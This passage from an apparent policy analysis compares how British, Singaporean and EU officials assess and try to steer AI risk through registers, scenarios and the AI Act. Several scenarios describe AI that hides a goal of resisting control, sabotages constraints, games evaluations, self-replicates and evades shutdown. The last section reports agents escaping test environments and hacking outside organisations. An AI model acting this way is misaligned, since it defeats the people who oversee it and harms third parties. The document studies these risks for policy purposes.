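- **Progress stalls.** AI systems do in moments some tasks that take people hours, but they remain unreliable and need a lot of help.
- **Progress slows.** They complete well-defined tasks that take people hours or days, and people review the important decisions.
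- **Progress continues.** They complete many professional tasks on a computer that would take a person a month, working within broad limits that people set.
- **Progress accelerates.** They match or surpass people at most or all cognitive tasks and can revise their own strategic goals. AGI and superintelligence are variants of this course.

Hobbs and colleagues used research by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, to make the scenarios concrete. METR measures the length of the tasks that AI systems can finish half the time, where length is the time a human expert would need. For software engineering tasks, that length had been doubling every seven months, and it would reach 24 days by mid-2030 if the trend held. In the fastest scenario, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The doubling times would then add up to at most 70 months (7 ÷ 0.1), so the projected task length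 would become infinite in under six years. The scenario can therefore only be a rough guide for a short period.

They set out evidence for and against each course. By one estimate, companies could keep increasing the computing power they use for training until 2030, reaching 10,000 times the amount used for GPT-4. More efficient methods had also halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. But AI systems were still poor at learning continuously and at noticing their own mistakes, and more computing might not fix that. Evidence was mixed on whether AI was speeding up software work, and might therefore speed up AI research. In trials at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, developers with coding assistants completed 26% more tasks. In a different trial, AI tools slowed experienced developers by about 20%, although the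 developers believed they were working faster.

The OECD team interviewed nine experts, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The experts' expectations for 2030 mostly fell between "slows" and "continues", but all thought a wide range of outcomes was plausible. Some thought superintelligence by 2030 was plausible, while others doubted that AI would match people even within decades. Progress during 2026 has ruled out a plateau at the level of late 2025, though AI could still stall at a higher level.

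Hobbs and colleagues gave no probabilities because they thought the uncertainty was too great, and the Government Office for Science says its *AI Scenarios 2030* are "not predictions". This is honest, but it leaves risk analysts without the probability that the scoring method requires. The chance that an AI agent disables a power grid by 2030 could easily be ten times higher if progress accelerates than if it stalls. In the invented example, a tenfold difference reversed the ranking.

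They also said that regulation, public investment, and access to energy and water could speed up or slow down AI's progress, but they did not estimate by how much. They pointed out that a data centre project in Chile had stopped temporarily over concerns about water.

### Britain's National Risk Register

The British register is the public version of a classified assessment. The 2023 edition lists 89 risks. Government officials assessed each as a "reasonable worst-case scenario", meaning the worst plausible version of an event after excluding highly unlikely variations. They estimated the chance of accidents and natural hazards over five years, and of malicious acts over two. They scored harm on seven dimensions, including deaths and damage to international relations.

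Tech Monitor reported that AI appeared in the register for the first time that year. It was not among the 89 scored risks because the government scored only acute risks, which are discrete events that may need an emergency response. The government classed AI as a chronic risk, a long-term challenge that gradually wears down the economy, national security or a way of life. Officials acknowledged that AI had implications "spanning chronic and acute risks". Their two examples were more misinformation and, if the country handled AI badly, a less competitive economy. Because AI had no score, readers could not compare it with a pandemic or a dam collapse.

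The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, responded that moving chronic risks out of the register made it important to assess them promptly elsewhere. It wanted the assessment to cover extreme risks and look 15 to 25 years ahead.

The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, covers 26 risks, including climate change, an ageing population and AI. The Government Office for Science and the Cabinet Office wrote it together. They judged that estimating probabilities works less well for problems this persistent and interconnected, so they used scenarios and workshops instead and did not rank the risks. Singapore's foresight staff have similar doubts about measuring likelihoods.

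The chapter on AI concentrates on frontier systems and warns that rapid advances could outpace safety measures. It covers bias, fraud, disinformation, lost jobs and an arms race that would make it harder for countries to agree on how to manage misuse, but it does not discuss loss of control. The chapter gives few figures, and its claim that the computing power used to train AI models is "currently doubling every 3-4 months" looks out of date. That rate would mean growth of at least eightfold a year. Hobbs and colleagues report that computing power has more than quadrupled each year since 2010, which implies a doubling time closer to six months. The British figure resembles the one that Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures gave for the years up to 2018.

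The analysis includes instructions for organisations that want to run their own workshops. Participants pick several chronic risks, write a scenario that combines them, and trace its consequences over 20 years. They should reject nothing as too improbable, but should also steer the discussion back if it becomes too utopian or dystopian. These last two instructions could conflict when the subject is AI, because a group that took the first seriously might well arrive at a catastrophe and then feel obliged to look for benefits in it.

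In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next National Risk Register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Jarvis (2026), a Cabinet Office minister, replied that such scenarios were in a separate AI risk register kept by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The new National Risk Register, published on 14 July, added seven risks (Defence Online, 2026). These included interference in democracy, a cyberattack on water infrastructure and a "digital resilience failure", which drew on the global IT outage of July 2024. None of the seven was an AI system acting against its operators' wishes. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) still lists AI as a chronic risk.

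Three months later, that classification already looked doubtful. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a ministerial statement to Parliament, Narayan (2026) announced a specialist capability for responding to major incidents involving AI agents. The minister wanted the country to prepare for serious incidents in which these systems "behave unexpectedly or act beyond their instructions". Such an incident would be a discrete event that needs an emergency response, which is how the government defines an acute risk.

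### Comparison and ownership

Scoring dangers has advantages over just listing them. Every specialist can argue that their own subject is urgent, and a minister who hears twenty such arguments has no good way to choose between them. Scoring requires the specialists to use the same scale. It also exposes the assumptions behind a judgement, so someone who disagrees can dispute a particular number. A finance ministry may find it easier to fund protection against a danger when officials have shown how that danger compares with flooding.

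The British system also assigns each risk to a lead department, which assesses it and makes sure that plans exist for responding to it, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). This is especially useful for AI because it affects hospitals, banks, schools and the armed forces, and each department could otherwise assume that another was dealing with it.

But a department that owns a risk can act only with the powers it has. The department responsible for the electricity grid can require backup systems and rehearse a restart, though it cannot tell a company in California how to train a model. Backup systems and rehearsals would help whether a storm or an AI agent caused a blackout. British planners deliberately prepare for consequences that many emergencies share, so the register naturally leads them to manage AI's effects rather than steer its development.

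A likelihood score can also make a risk that government can influence look like a trend outside its control. If experts give an AI accident a 1% chance, a reader cannot tell whether that figure assumes strict safety testing or none. Two scores, one with the proposed policy and one without it, would be more useful to a minister, because the difference between them shows how much the policy would change the likelihood. The minister may then have reason to spend more on a small danger with a cheap remedy than on a larger one that nobody can reduce.

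### Events with no record

Critics of scoring can object that there is no record from which to estimate the likelihood of AI's worst harms. No AI system has ever caused the collapse of a country, for example. A precise-looking score may therefore be little more than a guess, and officials may trust it more than the people who supplied it did.

However, risk analysts already score events with little or no record. The British register includes a nuclear miscalculation between other countries, and the 2026 edition gives a pandemic from an unknown pathogen a 5–25% chance within five years. For terrorism and cyberattacks, officials consider past frequency but also weigh an attacker's intent and capability against the target's vulnerability. A similar method could work for AI agents. Experts would assess what a system can do, how often it has ignored instructions in tests, and what it can access.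 The register also shows the uncertainty of each score with lines around its point on the grid.

Leaving AI unscored is also a judgement, because a finance ministry that funds the highest-ranked risks may give an unranked danger the same money as one that scored zero.

Analysts can also do without an exact probability by working out the probability at which the ranking would change. In the invented example, the AI failure matters more than the hospital attack if its chance is above £10 million ÷ £8 billion, or one in 800. Experts who cannot agree on an exact figure might still agree on whether it is above or below one in 800. If they cannot, the minister at least knows that the priority depends on an unresolved question and could pay for research that might answer it.

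### AI as a cause of other risks

AI also makes other items on a ranked list more likely, which is a harder problem for the ranking. The British chronic risks analysis links AI to seven other risks, including fraud, organised crime, cyberattacks and the design of bioweapons. In November 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre warned that Britain would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years (NCSC's *Cyber chief*). The register assesses malicious acts over the same two-year period.

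A list can miss much of the risk that AI adds. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten risks each have an expected loss of £100 million and that AI raises the likelihood of every one by 20%. AI then adds £20 million to each, or £200 million altogether, which is twice the original expected loss from any one of them. If AI had its own entry covering only accidents with AI systems, at £50 million, it would come last. The list would also miss the chance that AI could help to cause several disasters at once, such as a cyberattack and a wave of disinformation in the same week, each making the other harder to deal with.

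The government has partly answered this objection. Since the 2026 edition, its guide has required risk owners to provide evidence at every update of how chronic risks such as AI worsen acute ones. In the example, each of the ten owners would raise their figure by a fifth. This should improve plans for hospitals and power stations, and it is probably the most useful thing the register does about AI.

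It gives none of those owners much reason to deal with the common cause. Suppose £50 million spent on testing AI systems before release would remove the whole £200 million of extra loss. The country would save four times what it spent, but a department that paid the full £50 million would save only £20 million on its own risk. The science department's separate AI register could help by making one owner responsible for the whole £200 million. Ministers would still have to compare that total with the risks in the national register, where AI has no score.

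## The United Kingdom: AI futures that policy might change

In 2023, staff at the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) began writing scenarios of how AI might have changed the UK by 2030 if ministers took no new action. They then asked other departments to work out what would change the outcomes. The officials who keep Britain's risk registers, by contrast, want to know how likely a danger is and which department should deal with it.

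### The office's work before 2023

GO-Science had published a paper in late 2016 on AI's implications for decision-making. The paper explained machine learning and discussed its possible effects on productivity, public services and jobs, as well as who should be accountable when a program helps to make a decision. Those questions are about steering AI's effects. The office's later trend decks have a more passive format, collecting long-run changes, such as urbanisation, for civil servants to plan around. An official can see from a chart of past figures where a trend is heading, but not who could change it.

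### The 2023 paper on frontier AI

After the release of ChatGPT, the office began to focus on the most capable AI systems and the harm they might do. Between April and September 2023 its staff consulted more than 50 experts, often with deadlines that the staff admitted were unreasonable. The UK government published the findings that October in *Future risks of frontier AI*, just before it hosted an international summit on AI safety.

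GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), a longer report that drew on the same evidence, names 29 outside experts. Six of them worked for Google DeepMind, including its chief executive, Demis Hassabis. Most of the others came from universities, and two worked at the Cambridge centre on existential risk that had helped run Singapore's workshop in 2018. The October paper is wary of some of the people consulted for it. It warns that many who expect AGI soon have a commercial interest in it, and that companies need people to believe in the power of their models to attract investment.

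The experts' estimates of when AGI would arrive ranged from 2025 to 2070, and some thought it never would. Several people at the leading laboratories considered some form of it possible within five to ten years. Some experts thought more computing power and data would be enough, while others thought researchers would need new designs. The paper concluded that officials did not have to settle this, because a model can be dangerous at one task while lagging behind people at many others. That was sensible, since a government that waited for agreement on what counts as AGI might not act until well after the harm had occurred.

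The UK government paper sorts future risks into eight categories:

- AI gives malicious people new capabilities.
- Well-meaning people apply it to the wrong task.
- It performs its intended task badly, for example by making biased decisions.
- Several AI systems interact and produce results that nobody intended.
- It disturbs society, politics or the economy.
- People lose control of an autonomous model, which then does harm.
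- People come to rely on AI so heavily that they cannot go back.
- Public worry about AI keeps people from enjoying its benefits.

The last category is strange because it counts people's concern about the other seven as a danger in itself. But the list covers much more than the job losses on Singapore's 2016 card, and it gives loss of control the same standing as bias.

The paper also argued that a new capability creates a new risk only if the strategies for managing it fail. Every novel danger from AI is therefore a steerable risk almost by definition, because somebody chose those strategies and could have chosen better ones.

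### A threat that the experts could not rule out

On existential risk, the paper concluded that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" a threat from future frontier AI, but added that many experts thought it very unlikely, with few plausible ways for it to come about. Taken alone, that conclusion is little help to a minister, because the same could be said of many disasters and the paper gave no probability to distinguish this one.

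The paper's account of what would have to happen is more useful. A model would first have to gain control over something important, such as weapons or the financial system, and then use that control while defeating people's attempts to stop it. The paper describes three ways this could happen. A self-improving system might pursue its goals in ways that harm people and avoid correction. One company might pull so far ahead that its model ran several key systems, which then failed together. Or people might gradually hand over control until they depended on systems they did not understand.

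Each of these stories contains decisions that a government could influence. For example, someone has to connect the model to the financial system, and a regulator could forbid that. The paper lists possible measures, including a duty to report the training of very large models, safety assessments before deployment, limits on the tools a model can use, and tripwires that shut a system down when it misbehaves. Several of these would steer AI's development, a subject few other foresight units had discussed in such detail by 2023.

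The experts disagreed about whether the technical measures would work. Some doubted that developers could build a reliable off switch, because a capable model might learn to avoid it. They also disagreed about whether dangerous abilities such as self-replication would appear only if engineers designed them, or could emerge as models grew. This matters for regulation because a law can prohibit a company from designing a model to copy itself, but a ban on an ability that nobody intended or noticed is much harder to write.

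### From 27 uncertainties to five scenarios

The October paper included short versions of five scenarios. GO-Science describes its method in the longer report, which it dated January 2024 but published in April 2025. By then it had consulted more than 70 experts.

Its staff began with desk research and workshops, which produced 27 uncertainties ranging from the supply of computing power to public sentiment. They grouped these into five critical uncertainties and gave each one two extreme outcomes for 2030:

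- Capability: AI improves gradually and people oversee it closely, or an early AGI sets its own goals and improves itself.
- Ownership, access and constraints: a few large companies control the best models, or start-ups and open-source developers have them too.
- Safety: safety measures keep up with the technology, or they fall behind.
- Level and distribution of use: AI becomes part of many daily activities, or people use it much less.
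- Geopolitical context: countries share resources and align their rules, or they compete and go their own ways.

Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 32 combinations. The staff tested each outcome against every other and removed combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent. If the experts had ruled that wide-open access could never go with high safety, that one judgement would have removed eight of the 32, because the other three uncertainties can combine in eight ways.

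Thirteen combinations remained, and experts voted for the five that would make the most diverse and interesting set. They did not vote on likelihood, so the five are not a sample of probable outcomes. The staff then wrote a full story for each, restoring the detail that the two-way choices had left out, and scored it from 1 (low) to 5 (high) on every uncertainty.

| Scenario (first set) | Capability | Access | Safety | Use | Cooperation |
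|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |

In the row for Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, capability is 5 because a large company has released something it calls AGI, which can do almost any task without specific training. Access is 1 because the company keeps the model's inner workings secret and charges for its use. Use is 5 because businesses and households have adopted it widely. Cooperation is 2 because governments cannot agree on how to keep such systems safe.

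The 4 for safety in that row is hard to justify because it reflects how safe the system looks. In the scenario, the system has passed the agreed checks, but the evaluators do not know whether it behaves well generally or only when it detects a test. Some researchers fear that it could start improving itself without permission.

A more serious problem is that all three scenarios with controlled access score 4 or 5 for safety, while both with open access score 1 or 2. None of the five includes a plainly unsafe closed system built by a large and careful company, so officials who worked through them might well conclude that keeping AI in a few hands makes it safe. The office's own evidence is more balanced. The office notes that outside developers can find faults in open models, and that undetected biases in a few dominant closed models could spread widely.

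GO-Science also identified changes it considered more certain and included them in the background of every scenario. Frontier models would become more capable over the next few years, a small number of companies would stay at or near the frontier, AI would worsen existing harms such as disinformation, and more services would include it. These are effectively outside trends, though GO-Science does not call them that. The open questions in the scenarios are how far AI improves, who holds it and what people do with it.

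### What policy-off leaves out

Every scenario in the first set is policy-off, meaning that it includes no new action by the UK government. Officials could not use a scenario that already included a new regulator to find out what creating one would achieve.

The rule is narrower than it sounds, because existing British law still applies and foreign governments, companies and criminals can act freely. In the "Wild West" scenario, authoritarian states release some of the most advanced models, and British firms start to buy them. The report also does not follow the rule perfectly. The AGI in the knife's edge scenario has passed "agreed checks and guardrails". An exercise elsewhere in the report says government and the leading laboratories agreed these, so some official must have negotiated them.

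Although the scenarios are policy-off, GO-Science calls it "implausible to imagine the UK government does nothing" before 2030. A reader who opens the report in the middle could miss this, because British ministers mostly stand by in the scenarios.

The scenarios also deliberately exclude any largely benign future, a choice that is easily confused with the first. Most of the experts thought that reaching a good future would take government action. But a policy-off world could still turn out well by luck or through the efforts of other countries, and leaving out such worlds makes it hard to see what harm a policy might do. Suppose a department wants to require a licence for every advanced model. The licence will probably look attractive in four troubled scenarios and harmless in a fifth where AI disappoints. The department has no scenario in which AI is going well and the licence mainly delays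 new medicines.

To compensate, the report includes a separate sketch of a positive future, with higher productivity, more personal public services and faster science. The sketch lists these benefits but does not explain how they would come about.

### How officials put policy back in

One of the three types of exercise GO-Science recommends is a stress test. Officials ask what would help or hinder a proposed policy in each scenario, whether people in 2030 would call it a success, who would gain or lose, and what the government should start, stop or change now.

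A government department might consider requiring developers to submit their best models to a British inspectorate before selling them in the UK. In the "knife's edge" scenario, the inspectors would know which company to visit, but a clean result would prove little if the model behaved differently during tests. In the "Wild West" scenario, they would have to deal with many suppliers, some of them abroad and some giving their models away. In the scenario where AI disappoints, the inspectors could keep up, but they may not know which products to inspect because some companies have stopped telling customers that their products contain AI. The department might conclude that it also needs a way to find out about accidents after release, which would help in all three scenarios.

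In backcasting, officials choose a future they want and work backwards, asking what would have to be true in 2027, next year and now. They could apply this to the report's advice that policymakers make sure, well before the need arises, that developers can quickly recall or contain a dangerous model. If Britain wanted that ability by 2030, companies and hospitals might have to rehearse a withdrawal in 2029, after Parliament had passed a law in 2027. This year, officials would have to find out which hospitals could cope if a model were withdrawn overnight. The exercise requires officials to separate steps the government controls, such as changes to the law and to most hospitals, from steps it can only try to influence, such as the actions of a developer in California.

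The report offers an ambitious version of backcasting, in which officials design a whole new future for AI, and a modest one, in which they accept each of the five scenarios and improve the parts that Britain can influence. It includes the modest version because AI's capability and market structure are largely global, and British policymakers can only partly influence them. The report treats control more clearly than Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures did in 2021, when it sorted forces by how predictable they were. GO-Science also sorts them by predictability, but then asks separately who can change them.

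In the third exercise, officials ask whether their plans would survive a shock. For each uncertainty, the report lists "wildcards", described as possible but unlikely by 2030. One is a system that improves itself repeatedly until it outperforms every human at every task.

### What 32 members of the public wanted

GO-Science also wanted to know what people outside government and industry thought of the scenarios. Thinks, a research company, recruited 32 people in three places. Each attended one workshop in person and another online. Before and after seeing the scenarios, they discussed how much weight the country should give to safety, capability, use and constraints such as strict regulation.

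Participants agreed that safety came first. They wanted AI to be useful, but they wanted safety measures in place before developers made it more capable, and they saw constraints mainly as a way to achieve that. They liked the AI Disappoints scenario best. One participant found the other scenarios gloomier and said that in this one "society is still here, and jobs are still here". Some were willing to accept a good deal of wasted money for that outcome.

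The participants held government and regulators responsible for safe AI and for protecting jobs. They did not expect businesses to act on their own, whereas the report on Singapore's 2018 workshop had expressed hope that AI ethics would be largely self-regulatory. The UK participants also wanted companies that replaced workers with AI to help pay for retraining. This fits the scenario "AI Disrupts the Workforce", in which the technology does what its operators want and people still lose their jobs.

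Thirty-two people are too few to represent the country, and the office acknowledges that the exercise was faster and smaller than it would have liked. The material may also have made the participants more cautious, since none of the five futures was good, although they had expressed more concern than excitement before they saw any of it. They were asked to weigh broad qualities, and few people would rank safety low on such a list. It would have been a harder test to ask them to give up something specific for safety, such as a cancer treatment that arrives two years later.

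### The 2026 scenarios

In June 2026 GO-Science published a new set of scenarios, which it wrote with the science department and the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. It kept the method but rewrote all the scenarios. Four are clearly based on scenarios in the first set, and one is new.

In two of the scenarios, AI progress slows. In Slow Burn, adoption is cautious and AI disrupts less than people expected. In Open Frontier, models that anyone can download have nearly caught up with the best private ones, which helps both small businesses and criminals. In two others, progress continues until AI can do most of what a remote office worker does. In Augmented Growth, workers adapt and the economy booms, while in Transformation Economy, companies replace staff on a large scale and much of the profit goes abroad. In Take-Off, AI surpasses human experts at almost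 everything from 2029, and the leading system has hidden goals of its own.

| Scenario (2026 set) | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

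These scores come from the narratives. An annex gives Slow Burn a 2 for access instead of a 3, and a chart description puts cooperation in Augmented Growth at about 4 instead of 5.

There are now six uncertainties because job loss is scored separately from the use of AI. This was an improvement, since Augmented Growth scores 4 for adoption but only 2 for displacement, a difference that could not have been shown on the old scale.

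Comparing scores between the two sets is risky because the ends of the scales have moved. AI Disappoints and Slow Burn both score 1 for capability. In AI Disappoints, AI struggles with tasks that take several steps and usually needs close supervision. In Slow Burn, the least capable future considered plausible in 2026, it writes nearly all computer code and outperforms experts in cybersecurity. The top of the cooperation scale, meanwhile, has dropped. In the first set, the best outcome was for countries to share resources and align their rules in a world with less conflict. In the 2026 set, even in a future that scores 5, countries compete and build military AI, although they agree on some common standards.

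### From "safety" to "security"

The report renamed the "Safety" uncertainty "Security", explaining only that some of the new titles reflected their context more clearly. The institute that helped write the report had also replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its own name in 2025. A reader might suspect that the government had lost interest in accidents and now cared mainly about espionage and hacking.

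The contents only partly support that suspicion. The new heading still covers whether AI acts as intended, whether people can control it and whether they can understand its reasoning. It now also covers malicious use, which was listed under the use of AI in the first set. Bias, which used to appear alongside alignment, is no longer listed.

The definition of alignment also changed. In the first set, alignment meant that AI's behaviour matched the values of society. In 2026, it means that AI does what its operators intend. The newer definition is easier to test, because an operator can say what it wanted and nobody has to decide what society values. But a system that carried out a reckless company's instructions would meet the new definition but not the old one. The difference matters to governments because developers have their own reasons to make AI obey its operators, while protecting everyone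 else is usually a job for the law.

### A hopeful future without new British policy

Augmented Growth is the only scenario with no counterpart in the first set, and was added to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. In this scenario, most people keep their jobs, real wages grow as fast as they did in the 2000s, and AI generally does what its operators want.

This solves the problem with the earlier set, because a department can now see what Britain would lose by imposing a strict rule in a future that goes well. It also weakens the argument behind that set. In 2023 the absence of benign futures suggested that Britain had to act to avoid a bad outcome. If things can go well under policy-off assumptions, a minister could decide to wait and see.

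However, the good outcome depends on many policies, most of them made outside the UK. In the scenario, allies including the EU and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance, have agreed on international safety standards for the most capable systems. The UK belongs to the Five Eyes, so the scenario seems to include a British decision that the policy-off rule should have excluded. A minister who chose to wait and see would be relying on other countries' negotiators and on action by British colleagues.

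In this future, progress on safety came after dangerous accidents persuaded developers and governments to act. "Orbits", written by American forecasters in 2017, tells a similar story in which arms control follows a nuclear explosion. Societies do sometimes learn this way, as the history of air travel shows. But the explanation should worry people, because such learning works only if the early accidents are small enough to survive and clear enough for people to agree on the cause.

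### Misalignment moves to the centre

The first set divided the danger of uncontrolled AI between two scenarios. In Unpredictable Advanced AI, open-source agents seize data and computing power in pursuit of their tasks. In the knife's-edge scenario, a closed system may or may not be deceiving its evaluators. Take-Off combines the two and makes the deception certain. During training, its leading system acquired a goal of resisting control, and its developers did not notice. The system hides this goal skilfully, sabotages work that might limit its freedom, and runs critical systems because a race with China has led people to dismiss the warnings.

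The safety score for this scenario fell from 4 to 1, a change meant to reflect its themes more accurately. The change also fixes the worst flaw in the first set. Take-Off scores 2 for access and 1 for security, so officials now have to consider a dangerous system that belongs to a small, well-protected group. Rapid AI self-improvement, which was a wildcard in the first set, drives one of the five main scenarios in 2026.

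Because most of the misalignment appears in one extreme scenario, Take-Off, a department that finds it far-fetched may set the whole problem aside. Open Frontier provides a good reason not to. Capability scores only 1 in that scenario, yet operators occasionally lose control of AI systems, and some of these gather resources, copy themselves and evade attempts to shut them down. GO-Science also includes AI operating outside human control among the harms that could be significant even without dramatic advances. But the Open Frontier passage is only a few sentences long, in a scenario mostly about cheap, widely available models, and a hurried reader could miss it.

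### More alarm, fewer levers

The office became more direct about the danger between 2023 and 2026. In 2023 it said that nobody could rule out an existential threat. In 2026 one of its key findings was that AI could cause "serious, potentially even existential harms, without government intervention". It reported that there is no known way to make models reliably do what their operators intend, and it expected human-level abilities in high-risk areas, such as cyberattack, to arrive before a robust solution to this problem.

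Yet the newer report gives less policy advice. In the first set, every scenario ended with implications for policy. Besides the recall of dangerous models, these included help for workers who lose their jobs and ways to track or shut down open-source systems after release. The earlier report also named four things that would help in almost any future: international cooperation, better technical safety, less bias and wider AI skills. In the 2026 set, each scenario ends with an outlook to 2040, and the report states that its findings are not meant as policy prescription.

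There may be a good reason for not specifying how government should intervene. Thirteen government departments and bodies contributed to the workshops, and they would probably have found it easier to agree on a description of the future than on a law. Common scenarios also let them plan from the same assumptions while disagreeing about the remedy. But readers of the 2026 report who learn that government must intervene to prevent a catastrophe still have to run a workshop to work out how.

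### What the health department did with them

GO-Science says departments across government have used its scenarios, and describes one case in detail. The Department of Health and Social Care chose Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, extended them further into the future and discussed them with clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI industry. It wanted to find out where its current strategies might fail and which actions would make sense in all three scenarios.

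Before starting, the department changed the framework. GO-Science had called highly capable AI a critical uncertainty, but the department treated it as an external trend and a baseline assumption. It reasoned that advanced AI would exist and that the important question was how Britain would use, govern and benefit from it.

This is reasonable for a health department, which cannot slow down a laboratory in California and would be foolish to plan only for weak AI. The department also reinterpreted security as whether governance could manage risk "without constraining competitiveness", which is a very different concern from a system deceiving its developers. Specialists in loss of control had helped to write the scenarios, but after a department with other duties adapted them, they were mostly about adoption, dependence on foreign suppliers and the effects on patients and staff.

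Each department could make the same sensible choice, and then none would use the scenarios to ask whether anyone should change the course of AI itself. A shared set of futures does not prevent this unless some department is responsible for asking that question for the rest.

### Why outcomes might depend on governance

The 2026 report describes what happens as "contingent on governance, incentives and institutional capacity". Two of its scenarios, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, both score 3 for AI capability, but unemployment stays stable in one and reaches the level of a recession in the other. Slow Burn and Open Frontier both score 1 for capability, but security is 4 in the first and 2 in the second. If equally capable AI can lead to such different results, a government is mistaken to treat AI as a single force with fixed consequences.

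A government can hold this position without knowing how fast AI will improve. Some experts the office consulted thought AGI was a few years away and others thought it impossible, but they could still agree that tested models, trained staff and cooperation between countries would help. A government can also take severe harm seriously without claiming that it is likely, because even a small probability may be a good reason to act if the harm would be permanent and the intervention is cheap.

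The scenarios illustrate the claim but cannot prove it, because their endings are invented. Some of the differences between the paired scenarios also have little to do with governance. Workers in Augmented Growth keep their jobs partly because there is too little computing power to replace them all, so they could lose those jobs if more data centres are built.

Take-Off, the worst-case scenario, offers the strongest reason to intervene, but Britain has very little influence in it. A partnership between the American government and its leading companies controls the best systems, and the UK receives limited access several months later. By then, a British minister who wanted to change the system's goals could not order anyone to do it.

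Defenders of the approach can reply that 2029 is the wrong place to start. The office says officials can also backcast from a future they want to avoid to find the warning signs. In Take-Off, people ignored safety concerns, connected the system to critical infrastructure and let it run there after its reasoning had become too opaque to check. Britain could refuse to connect such a system to its own power stations and hospitals. The other two decisions belong mostly to American companies and their government, and Britain would have to persuade them while it still had something to offer.

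## Can a single government change the course of AI?

In the British Take-Off scenario, ministers cannot give orders to the American companies that matter most. Singapore's officials have long assumed much the same about their own country, which ETHOS's *AI, Technology & Singapore* (2025) calls "particularly vulnerable". The argument for adaptation that follows from this has three steps:

1. A few companies in the United States and China build the frontier systems.
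2. Other states cannot stop those companies or redirect their work.
3. Any effort those states spend on steering is therefore wasted, and they should spend it on adapting.

People disagree about whether a single government can steer how AI develops, but hardly anyone denies that it can steer AI's effects at home, for instance by deciding what its hospitals may use AI for.

### Where the frontier developers are

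The first premise is close to the truth. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that had no frontier developer at the end of July 2026. Its threshold for a frontier developer comes from a Californian law, which covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Outside estimates put France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere below that threshold. Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, but it belongs to an American company that could presumably train its models elsewhere if British law became inconvenient.

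AI is not an outside trend for every government, however. In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its most advanced models, less than two weeks after the company had extended access to institutions in fifteen partner countries. The government also barred OpenAI from publicly releasing GPT-5.6. It later lifted both restrictions, according to *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026). A single government can therefore quickly change which systems are released by companies under its jurisdiction. An American forecaster is wrong to treat AI's development as beyond government control, though a Finnish forecaster may not be.

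### What a large market can achieve

Governments without frontier developers can still set conditions on sales. Whether this changes the model depends on what the developer's alternatives cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company makes a profit of €2 billion in Europe. Complying with a European rule would cost €500 million if the company changed its model everywhere, and €1 billion if it built a separate European version. The company changes the model everywhere, because that costs less than a separate version or losing the European profit. But if the rule only requires documents, the company can produce them for perhaps €10 million and leave the model unchanged.

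Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement about which case the EU's AI Act resembles. On one view, companies can easily limit compliance to Europe, because the trained model, which is the expensive part, stays the same and only the risk assessments and disclosures differ. On the other, the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, so companies that have signed the code will follow it worldwide. Both could be right about different duties, since a company can write a risk report for Europe alone but can hardly limit to Europe the measures that keep a model securely contained during training.

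A small country has less influence. If the company in the example makes only €50 million there, it will leave rather than spend €500 million changing its model. If twelve such countries had the same rule, the company would stand to lose €600 million, enough to change its decision.

Market power also depends on a government being able to block a developer's sales, and people can download a model with public weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) without the developer making a sale. In GO-Science's Open Frontier scenario, Western regulation carries "little weight over leading Chinese systems", which are cheap and widely available.

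### The AI Act since August 2026

The EU has the strongest legal powers of any government without a frontier developer. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act against companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe, wherever they are based (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models*).

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers that the EU AI Office can use in sequence. It can demand documents. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model, with access that may extend to source code. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk or, in the extreme case, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can also make a developer's promises legally binding. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's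 parent company, that would be more than €9 billion.

On paper, these powers cover development as well as effects. The Commission told Soares that a developer's duties apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement" (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026). Some lawyers are less sure, because the Act is a product law centred on when a company places something on the market, and it exempts research.

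The summer's incidents fell into this gap. An OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model broke into the systems of three outside organisations. If the research exemption covers such tests, the EU has much less influence over how companies develop AI than over what they sell, even when the danger arises during development.

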